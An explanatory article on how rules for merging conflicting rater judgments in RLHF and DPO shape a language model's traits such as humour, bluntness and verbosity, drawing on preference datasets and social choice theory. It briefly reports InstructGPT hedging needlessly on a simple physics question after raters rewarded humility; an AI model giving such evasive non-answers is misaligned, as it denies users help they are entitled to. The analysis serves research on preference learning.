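# How rules for resolving annotator disagreement shape a model's character

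## From conflicting ratings to one training signal

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text by training on a large amount of writing. Its developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Much of this later training relies on people, called annotators or raters, who score the model's replies or choose the better of two. Annotators often disagree. For example, one may enjoy a joke in an answer about tax that another finds unprofessional. The training algorithm needs a definite signal, so developers use an aggregation rule to combine the conflicting opinions into one. The rule may be a majority vote, an average, or a veto for anyone who sees harm, and sometimes nobody has chosen it deliberately.

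The rule matters because ratings help to form a model's character, the traits of manner and judgment it shows across conversations, such as warmth, humour, directness, caution and wordiness. Character is distinct from ability. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring such traits, gives the example of several models that all correctly explain the abbreviation HTTP. GPT-5.5 does so in very few words, while a Claude model writes more and adds bold type and emojis.

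Nearly everyone likes some traits, such as accuracy, and the choice of rule will hardly affect those, but other traits divide people. A minority-valued quality is a trait that fewer than half of raters reward, but that those raters value strongly. Dry humour, bluntness and brevity are plausible examples. Lowest-common-denominator output is a reply that no one objects to but that few or no raters rank first. A common worry about AI assistants is that training on merged ratings removes minority-valued qualities and leaves the lowest common denominator. Whether this happens depends a good deal on the rule for merging the ratings.

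### How ratings become behaviour

Raters usually either score a single reply, say from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), or compare two replies to the same prompt and say which is better, often with a degree of preference. Developers mostly train on comparisons, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), and they can make comparisons from scores by pairing a high-scoring reply with a lower-scoring one. The degree of preference is often discarded. Early work at Anthropic, for example, collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced each to a record of which reply won. A rater who loved the dry reply therefore counts the same as one who found it marginally better. When only a few people value a quality strongly, the strength of their preference is lost before anyone combines the opinions of different raters.

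The next step is to train a reward model, which is typically a language model altered to output a single number for a reply. Its usual basis is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B when the replies have reward scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the comparisons, where r is a response's score and σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability.

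The formula contains one score per reply and no term for who is judging. If 60% of raters prefer A, it treats all the raters as applying the same standard with some error, and A as slightly better by that standard. It cannot represent six people liking A and four disliking it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that the standard method, fitting one reward model to the judgments of diverse people, already aggregates their preferences, in a way they call "rather intransparent or flawed".

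In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A setting called β controls the strength of a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from where it started. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states that, in the best achievable result with this penalty, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β).

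Direct preference optimization (DPO) reverses that relation to infer rewards from a model's probabilities. The reward of a reply equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. Developers can therefore use the language model's own probabilities in the Bradley-Terry formula and train directly on preferred and rejected replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced this method, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula's assumption of one score per reply.

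### Why a repeated reward becomes a trait

A single rating hardly changes a model, but a small advantage that recurs over thousands of prompts can turn a mild preference in the ratings into a nearly constant habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer with or without a joke, and answers with jokes earn 0.6 points more. Given the relation between reward and probability, the share of answers with jokes rises from 50% to about 65% when β is 1. When β is 0.2, the penalty is weaker and the share rises to about 95%.

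Nor does anyone have to reward the trait as such. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how the average level T of any trait changes in one training step. For traits that one can read off the reply itself, it is

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how much of the trait a reply shows, ω is the factor by which the step multiplied that reply's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Biologists know this as the selection part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection shifts the average trait in a population. Soubki and colleagues first checked it on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. They rewarded only a hidden "quality". Traits that happened to go along with quality rose, traits that went against it fell, and a trait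 that no reply showed could not move at all. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint and rewarded nothing but correct answers. The formula closely tracked the change in how far wrong hints swayed the model.

Neither test concerned humour or bluntness, but the same arithmetic should apply. If raters tend to choose longer and tidier replies, and such replies contain few jokes, jokes will decline although nobody voted against them. The first of these conditions is roughly what Findeis and colleagues found in data from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' replies. Choices were positively associated with structured formatting (0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1) and verbosity (0.16), and negatively with concision (−0.09). These are correlations, and people may have chosen for other reasons. The zero case in the artificial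 policy also implies that once a quality has vanished from a model's replies, further ratings can't restore it, because raters never see it.

Rewards can also change a model's behavior outside the setting where developers apply them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' odd habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the reward meant to encourage the personality scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem. As the words became more common under the Nerdy instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Staff also reused model-written replies as later training data, which could strengthen the habit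 further. This case did not involve disagreement between raters.

A model can also become bland for reasons other than how ratings are merged. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that established much of the standard training recipe. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected their own instructions. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Developers also shape character through character training, in which they curate examples of how the model should and should not behave. Lambert describes this as the core method for giving leading models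 their default personality. Outsiders don't know what balance of human and AI preference data those models get. An aggregation rule is therefore one of several causes of a model's character, and hedging is weak evidence of which rule its developers used.

### The rules

Many datasets never record disagreement between annotators. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, although their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. They noted that repeated labelling could reveal where raters disagree, and that in such cases aligning to the average preference "may not be desirable". Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets still either use one annotator per item or publish one merged label. Nvidia first released HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, with only the mean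 of each reply's scores, and added the individual ratings later.

When an item has several ratings, most rules act on the labels before any model is trained on them. Majority vote keeps the label or reply that most raters chose and discards the other ratings, so a six-to-four split produces the same training signal as a ten-to-zero one. Averaging uses the mean of the raters' numerical scores, which reflects how strongly they feel but also lets them shift the result by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters whose honest scores are 3, 6 and 6, with a mean of 5. If the rater who would have given a 3 reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to that rater's honest score.

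Keep-all means that every individual rating enters training as its own example. It is still a rule for resolving disagreement, because the reward model has to produce one score per reply, and fitting it merges the ratings. The result is close to the Borda count, an old voting method that scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. Conitzer and colleagues remark that some standard approaches to RLHF use the Borda count implicitly.

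A consensus filter keeps only the items on which raters agree, which makes the data cleaner but can shrink the dataset considerably. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how the choice of rater pool affects model rankings, found only 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. Training on those alone would discard nearly three quarters of the dataset, presumably including most of the comparisons people find debatable.

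A veto rule rejects a reply if any rater, or a small fixed share of raters, flags it as harmful, however high its other scores are. Raters normally flag harm separately from rating how much they like the reply. For example, when Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply gave harmful advice.

The worst-group rule, or maximin, usually acts later, on the reward. The developer estimates how well each reply would satisfy each rater or group of raters, then favours whatever gives the least satisfied of them the highest score. This requires knowing who gave each rating, or at least inferring groups from the pattern of ratings.

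Last, a distributional target keeps the spread of opinion, and it can do so at any stage: in the labels ("60% prefer A" in place of "A won"), in the predicted reward (a range of scores for each reply), or in the mix of replies that the model gives. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for mixing replies on controversial questions, since always giving the same answer will leave out considerations on one side. The choice of stage matters a great deal in practice, because a spread kept in the labels can nearly disappear from the model's replies. If the labels record that 60% prefer A, the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of about 0.4. If the two replies start out equally likely, reinforcement learning with β at 0.1 will then produce A about 98% of the time.

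Conitzer and colleagues describe several points where a developer could apply an explicit rule. The developer could merge several people's rankings before training the reward model, predict each person's ratings and merge the predictions, or simulate a vote over candidate replies, even at the moment a user sends a prompt. DPO rules out some of these options because it has no separate reward model whose outputs could be merged, so the rule must act on the labels or inside the training formula. The choice of rule can determine the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods that treat all voters equally each put a different option first.

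The right rule may depend on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. If raters stand in for designers who can't judge every reply themselves, disagreement is mostly noise and a yes-or-no label will usually do. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the developer wants to know the spread of opinion, so a percentage is the better label. If they resemble a small legislature with some right to decide, majority rule is the natural starting point, though philosophers dispute its authority, and there may be reason to give certain groups more weight. These distinctions are hard to apply to humour or bluntness because a split vote doesn't show why the raters disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that with three raters a two-to-one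 split may mean only that someone misread the post.

### Ten raters and three replies

Suppose someone asks a model whether to open a fourth coffee shop on a street that has three. The model can give a blunt opinion (D), a dry joke that makes the same point (W), or a hedged summary of both sides (H). Ten raters score the replies from 1 to 5. Six give D a 4, W a 3 and H a 2. The other four give W a 5, H a 3 and D a 2. One rater flags D as harmful, another flags W, and nobody flags H.

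| Rule | Where it acts | What training receives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Labels | D over W, D over H, W over H | D |
| Averaging | Labels | W 3.8, D 3.2, H 2.4 | W |
| Keep-all | Labels, with the merging left to the reward model | All 30 individual comparisons | W, narrowly |
| Consensus filter | Labels | W over H | No verdict on D |
| Veto | Labels | D and W rejected | H |
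| Worst-group | Reward | Lowest group score: W 3, D 2, H 2 | W |
| Distributional target | Mix of replies | Share of first choices | About 60% D, 40% W |

Under majority vote, D beats each of the other replies by six votes to four, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. A model trained on these labels would be blunt rather than bland, even though four raters like D least.

Only a minority of four raters put the dry joke first, but they give it full marks, and it wins under averaging because averaging counts how strongly raters feel. The win is fragile, since D would have led by 3.6 to 3.4 if those four had felt less strongly and given W 4 and D 3. The worst-group rule also picks W, but because it is the only reply that neither group scores below 3.

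Keep-all gives the odder result, because it ranks W above D even though most raters prefer D. Each rater makes three comparisons, and of the thirty in total, W wins fourteen, D twelve and H four. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all thirty puts W's score about 0.3 above D's and 1.5 above H's. Those scores imply that 58% of raters prefer W to D, when only 40% do. A single score per reply cannot reproduce all three pairwise results, and W's unanimous win over H raises its score above D's. The same opinions therefore produce different characters depending on whether they are merged by majority before training or by the reward model.

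The consensus filter keeps only the preference for W over H. The filtered data provides no signal about D, so the model's final bluntness will depend on how blunt it was before this training and on any side effects of training on that preference.

The veto leaves H, although all ten raters prefer W to it. H is lowest-common-denominator output in the strict sense that no rater objects to it and none ranks it first. This result depends heavily on the threshold. If the rule required two flags to reject a reply, D and W would both stay in, and some other rule would have to choose between them. Only the distributional target keeps both bluntness and humour, but any given user may get the one they like less.

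The scores in this example were invented to make the rules give different results, so they show only what can happen. Real raters might split less sharply, or over something other than humour, and a trained model might blur distinctions that are clear in the example. Evidence of what does happen comes from preference datasets, proofs in social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions), controlled training experiments, studies of harm labels, and observation of released models.

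## What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual ratings behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so that others could see how often raters disagreed and about what.

In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of replies. They chose the one they preferred or declared a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from those scores, treating a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant.

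A pair of replies counts as diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater's preference was significant. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 meet this definition. Raters less often had significant preferences for opposite replies. In the test samples, this happened in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%).

Overall agreement was low. Zhang and colleagues measured a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and large gaps between raters lower it more than small ones. The two datasets used different prompts and different ways of rating, so the difference in kappa doesn't mean that MultiPref's raters had more varied tastes.

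The first public release of HelpSteer2 left out the items with high disagreement and had about 10,000 pairs, compared with about 12,000 in the full set. Anyone who trained on that release was therefore training on data filtered for consensus.

### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the list consistently. They agreed moderately well, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

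| Cause | Example of what divides raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | Two valid readings of one prompt | 20% | 22% |
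| Safety | Whether to advise on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Attempting a garbled sum or calling it impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Helping to design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Different ways to push back on a loaded question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons, so each column adds up to about 160%. Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets, and errors contribute to only a minority of splits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference. Standard training treats it as noise, however, and reward models trained on these ratings score split pairs much as they score agreed ones. Refusals divided raters mainly in MultiPref, but harm judgments are unstable in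 other datasets too.

The table is better evidence that raters disagreed over acceptable replies than of why they disagreed. The researchers inferred the causes from the replies and did not ask the raters. They also coded only pairs that raters disagreed on. If replies in pairs that raters agreed on differ in length just as often, length may not have caused the disagreements.

Humour and bluntness don't have their own rows. The researchers may have counted them under aesthetic taste, or the replies may rarely have differed in humour or bluntness. If they rarely differed, the ratings contain little information about which raters like either.

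### The traits that choices reward

The causes of disagreement don't reveal which way raters lean on average. Findeis and colleagues measure this by asking an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reply in each pair shows more of a given trait, and then checking how often people chose that reply. They report a figure called strength:

strength = kappa × relevance

Kappa here rescales the rate of agreement so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI model identified one reply as showing more of the trait. Suppose the model identifies one reply as wordier in 80% of pairs, and people chose the wordier reply in 70% of those. Kappa is then 0.4, and strength is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

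In 10,000 English-language conversations from Chatbot Arena in the summer of 2024, people tended to prefer longer responses and structured formatting. They also favoured factual correctness (0.11), more examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10), and disfavoured an avoidant tone (−0.07), admissions of limits or uncertainty (−0.05), refusals (−0.05) and follow-up questions at the end (−0.03). Of the qualities that a minority might value, brevity was the least favoured. These results are some evidence against the idea that popular preference by itself produces hedging.

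MultiPref also allows a comparison between its experts and crowdworkers. Findeis and colleagues split each group's ratings into two sets, and the results for the two sets differed by at most 0.02.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
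| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts also leaned towards long, formatted replies, but less strongly than the other raters. GPT-4 Turbo, which also rated the pairs, leaned that way at least as strongly as the human non-experts. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI raters may rely on simpler rules of thumb. Replacing crowdworkers with experts would therefore weaken the pressure towards such replies but not reverse it.

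PRISM is a dataset of about 8,000 conversations, mostly on controversial or value-laden subjects. Like people on Chatbot Arena, its raters preferred wordy, confident and accurate replies, but they favoured politeness and disliked casual language more strongly.

### How a divided group pushes one way

In MultiPref, verbosity is both the most common cause of disagreement and a trait that raters strongly reward. These findings are compatible. If four raters judge every pair and each has a 70% chance of choosing the longer reply, they will split on about 75% of pairs. But a majority will favour the longer reply in 65% of pairs and the shorter one in only 8%, with ties in the rest. Among pairs with a majority, the longer reply wins 89% of the time. Majority vote therefore turns a moderate preference into a nearly uniform training signal, even though raters disagreed on most pairs.

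Suppose each pair of replies goes to four people at random. If everyone chooses the longer reply 70% of the time, the votes will split in the same proportions as if 70% of people always chose the longer reply and 30% always chose the shorter one. In the first case, everyone has the same mild, unreliable preference. In the second, nearly a third of people consistently want brevity and are usually outvoted. Telling the two cases apart requires more than vote counts. It takes a record of who gave each rating, and enough ratings from each person to see a pattern.

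*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used Community Alignment, a dataset in which people rated replies to conversations about values, to estimate how much each trait's effect on ratings varied from rater to rater. Raters disagreed most, by far, about whether replies should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Raters as a whole strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Majority labels in this dataset would therefore nearly always favour lists over paragraphs.

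### One joke, several audiences

Movva and colleagues also compared datasets. They trained a neural network to find recurring differences between paired replies, described each difference in words, and estimated how it changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early preference dataset from Anthropic. An informal tone helped strongly on Chatbot Arena, but raters in PRISM disliked it more than any other trait compared.

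Raters also disagreed about bluntness. A definitive, unqualified answer raised a reply's win rate by 8 percentage points on Reddit. In PRISM, asserting definitive opinions lowered it by 8 points, but declining to express a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. PRISM's raters seem to have wanted a more cautious model than Reddit users did, but one that still engages with the question while staying balanced.

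Users of the same website can have opposite tastes. *PrefPalette* (2025), a study of preferences across Reddit communities, found that sarcasm and directness matter a lot in r/MaliciousCompliance, a forum for stories of petty revenge. Longer comments tended to do better in r/AskHistorians (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06). Most people in one community may therefore want a quality that only a minority values across the whole dataset.

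Differences between datasets can reflect the setting as well as the people, so they are weaker evidence about people than they seem. PRISM encouraged people to raise subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone might dislike a joke in that conversation but enjoy it under a Reddit post. Developers still often train on a mix of datasets, and opposite preferences may then partly cancel out. The result could be an unplanned majority vote between audiences, with the model joking or not depending on which dataset supplied the most pairs.

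Correlations can also mislead within a single dataset. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. The raters were probably penalising digression rather than showing a lack of concern for the environment, as 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability in general, even when they are relevant.

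The strength figures have the same limit. Length, examples and headings often occur together, so some of the apparent demand for headings may be demand for detail. To show that raters dislike dry humour itself, a researcher would have to give them replies that differ in little besides the humour.

### Divided taste in humour

Studies outside AI training show individual taste more clearly, because they often collect many ratings from each person. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) analysed ten public datasets in which people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. People agreed least about jokes. Across 11,067 people who rated jokes from −10 to 10, a person's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the average ratings of others.

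This variation was only partly random. Given 20 of a person's ratings, Higashi's model predicted the rest better than a model of the average person did. People therefore have some stable taste in jokes, which averaging across raters discards.

How much that loss matters depends on whether raters have opposite tastes or share the same taste to different degrees. If everyone likes wordplay but some like it more, a reward for wordplay suits everyone to some degree. If some people dislike it, the same reward works against them. Higashi found clear signs of opposite tastes in art. Most of the 553 raters in one dataset leaned the same way on abstract and figurative work, but 28% leaned the other way. Tastes varied continuously, with no gap separating the 28% from the other raters. For jokes, a model that allowed for opposite tastes predicted ratings hardly better than one that allowed only for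 different degrees of the same taste. Higashi warns that such comparisons can miss real reversals, so this finding is tentative.

The art result also depended on who was rating. When 129 university students in Japan and China judged 2,345 of the same works, the differences between individuals were much smaller. The share of people with a minority taste therefore depends on the pool of raters as well as on the quality they are judging. A developer who recruits a different pool may find that this share is larger, smaller or close to zero before applying any aggregation rule.

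*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) studies humour using records of an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Choosing the card that is most popular overall matches the player's pick 19% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. This is only weak evidence that players share little taste in humour, because the popularity score ignores the sentence, and a good joke depends on how well the card fits the sentence. The researchers also could not use these records to measure how often two people would choose the same card.

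Five language models playing the same rounds matched the human choice 13% to 18% of the time, but they matched one another 21% to 45% of the time. Part of the agreement among models came from shared favourite topics and a tendency to pick cards in certain positions on the list. So if developers replace human raters with several AI models, agreement among the models may be a poor guide to what people find funny.

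### Experts and the crowd in fiction

Raters' expertise made little difference to which response they preferred in MultiPref, but it may matter more in fiction. In earlier studies, ordinary readers sometimes preferred AI-written stories to human ones, while literary experts consistently preferred the human ones. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain this difference by pooling five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's choices from these features.

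The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about the development of themes, variety of style and the emotional course of the story. Averaging their ratings would favour the larger group, which in most annotation projects will be the lay readers. However, the lay readers and the experts came from different datasets, with different stories and rating forms, so some of the gap may come from the material they read.

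Experts may also be easier to learn from, because they can more often state what they value. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million judgments, from Reddit votes to magazine selections and prizes, on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including jokes and short stories. For each kind of judgment, they compared a model trained on the texts and judgments with one that used only written criteria and simple automatic checks. Written criteria were best at capturing the shared taste behind expert selections and worst at capturing the shared taste behind community votes. A developer who replaces raters with a written guide to good style may therefore lose more of what the public likes than of what editors like.

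People share some taste in creative writing, and a model can learn it. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen so that errors and large differences in length would not determine which text people preferred. Conventional reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. The best model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% on the English pairs. But the benchmark included a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators agreed on which text was better, which is a milder form of consensus filter. The result therefore doesn't show how models handle a style that some readers love and others can't stand.

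### Agreeing about the reply but not the winner

Raters may disagree about whether a joke is funny, or they may agree that it is funny and disagree about whether it belongs in an answer about tax. In the second case, they all see the joke's humor but give it different weight.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, studied disagreement mainly among AI judges, which are language models that choose the better of two replies. They had 21 judges assess 50,013 pairs, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. On pairs that divided the judges substantially, two judges picked the same winner only 49.8% of the time but gave the same answer about an attribute 84.3% of the time. For one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which reply was better, but all 19 found reply B more specific, and all 18 who answered consistently about insight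 found reply A more insightful.

Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 cases that had divided the models. They agreed 57.6% of the time about the winner and 92.8% of the time about attributes. This is the most direct human evidence, but it is limited. The researchers selected the cases by hand, and the human study covered only 55 attribute comparisons, including those from two control cases. Raters would also agree almost automatically on attributes that are easy to see, such as which reply is more detailed.

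The AI judges agreed much less on some attributes that mattered a great deal. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which reply was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Some disagreements that look like matters of taste may therefore be about facts.

High agreement figures can also mislead when an attribute is rare. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 26 professional writers to mark which expressions in passages of fiction were novel. Their agreement was 0.78 on a form of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 50%. But the writers marked only about 7% of expressions, and two people who each marked 7% at random would already score about 0.74. The 0.78 is therefore weak evidence that writers find the same expressions novel.

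Differences in priorities seem to explain part of the disagreement between AI judges. Cao and colleagues estimated how heavily each judge weighted each attribute. These weights differed between judges but were stable when the researchers recalculated them on another part of the data. The researchers then kept every attribute judgment fixed and changed only the weights to fit human or benchmark labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

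Recording what raters noticed in a reply separately from whether they wanted it can preserve information about qualities that only a minority value. A developer can use the data to build a model that jokes with some users if it shows that two raters found a reply dry and funny and that one of them wanted this, but not if it shows only that the reply lost by one vote.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

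Xu and colleagues distinguish genuine differences of opinion from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. They argue that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, and that a dataset should record genuine differences. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

Asking the same person again can show how stable a preference is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier answers. Choices they had first marked as only slightly better were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped them from their model tests and used only the strong preferences. Ten people judging one kind of task are too few to be conclusive, but the result bears on the rates of disagreement in MultiPref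 and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as diverging when one rater strongly prefers a reply and another slightly prefers its rival, and some of those slight preferences would probably have changed within days. The share of pairs with significant preferences on both sides, 12% to 15%, is a safer estimate of real conflict.

When a rater's past choices help predict their later ones, that is evidence that their disagreement with other raters is signal rather than noise. Higashi found this for jokes and art, and Movva and colleagues found it for formatting. Movva and colleagues learned each rater's taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations, which improved their predictions of that rater's other choices by only about 1%. Individual taste in style is therefore real, but this one trait explains little of what people choose. A large dataset isn't enough by itself to separate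 personal taste from noise. Spangher and colleagues analyzed 317 million judgments and still had to combine the two in a single leftover term.

Disagreement among raters contains both signal and noise. Strong preferences that a rater repeats carry information that is lost in majority labels, while many slight preferences may change when the rater is asked again. Keeping every label retains both kinds of preference, and keeping only the examples raters agree on removes both.

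When disagreement reflects real differences in preference, those differences seem to be more individual than demographic. Higashi's model could predict from a person's ratings whether they preferred abstract art, but the same information was almost useless for predicting their age or sex. People with a minority taste in art were no more likely than others to have one in fashion or landscapes. Fettach and colleagues found no clear demographic differences in how well AI models matched players' sense of humour, although their sample was too small to detect subtle ones. Movva and colleagues did find that some preferences varied with country, gender and politics. A demographically balanced pool of raters may therefore help with political or cultural disagreements, but it doesn't ensure that people who like dry jokes or short answers are well represented.

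## What theory says about majority votes and averages

Keep-all is in effect an election under the Borda count. Social choice theorists have proved which replies the Borda count, majority voting and averaging each favour when raters disagree because they want different things. All of these proofs simplify how reward models work, some severely.

### Why reward models reproduce the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the connection for ratings with hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rating but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context includes each rater's taste, mood and reading of the instructions.

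Suppose a prompt has m possible replies, and p(a, b) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers reply a to reply b. The Borda count of a is its average chance of winning across all m replies, with a counting as a tie against itself:

BC(a) = (1/m) × Σ p(a, b)

The theorem is that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula scores reply a above reply b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. It assumes unlimited ratings, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Training may include a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution.

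The proof starts at the end of training, when no small change to any reply's score would improve the fit. Leaving the penalty aside, this condition for reply a comes to

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other replies c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets each other reply once. The right side is the number it gets on average from real raters. A fully trained reward model therefore gets every reply's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now suppose a wins more often than b but has no higher a score. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the model would predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the matching totals. So a must have the higher score, and the same reasoning works in reverse.

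This explains why, under keep-all, the dry joke in the coffee-shop example scored higher than the blunt reply that most raters preferred.

Neural reward models don't meet these assumptions exactly, but in a small artificial test, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores closely matched the Borda count. They also trained reward models on real chatbot replies, where half the labels reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

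In the original data, provocative prompts mostly came with harmlessness labels, so the combined model could work out from the prompt which standard applied. To keep this context hidden, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard. Prompts could also reveal which character traits an annotator prefers. If people who enjoy dry humour also tend to ask different questions from everyone else, a reward model can learn to reward dryness on their questions, and neither group outvotes the other.

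### Why strong feelings count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how the Borda count can do harm with an imaginary assistant that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The change is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

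Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of satisfaction when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but a response that mentions it loses four comparisons out of five.

The Borda count can also be written as the average, across raters, of a reply's percentile among all the replies each rater could have seen. A reply can't score above the top percentile with any rater, however much they love it. If a rater's opinions follow a bell curve, improving a reply from average to good raises its percentile a lot, but improving it from good to superb barely raises it. Strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than in an average of satisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can be an advantage, since catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

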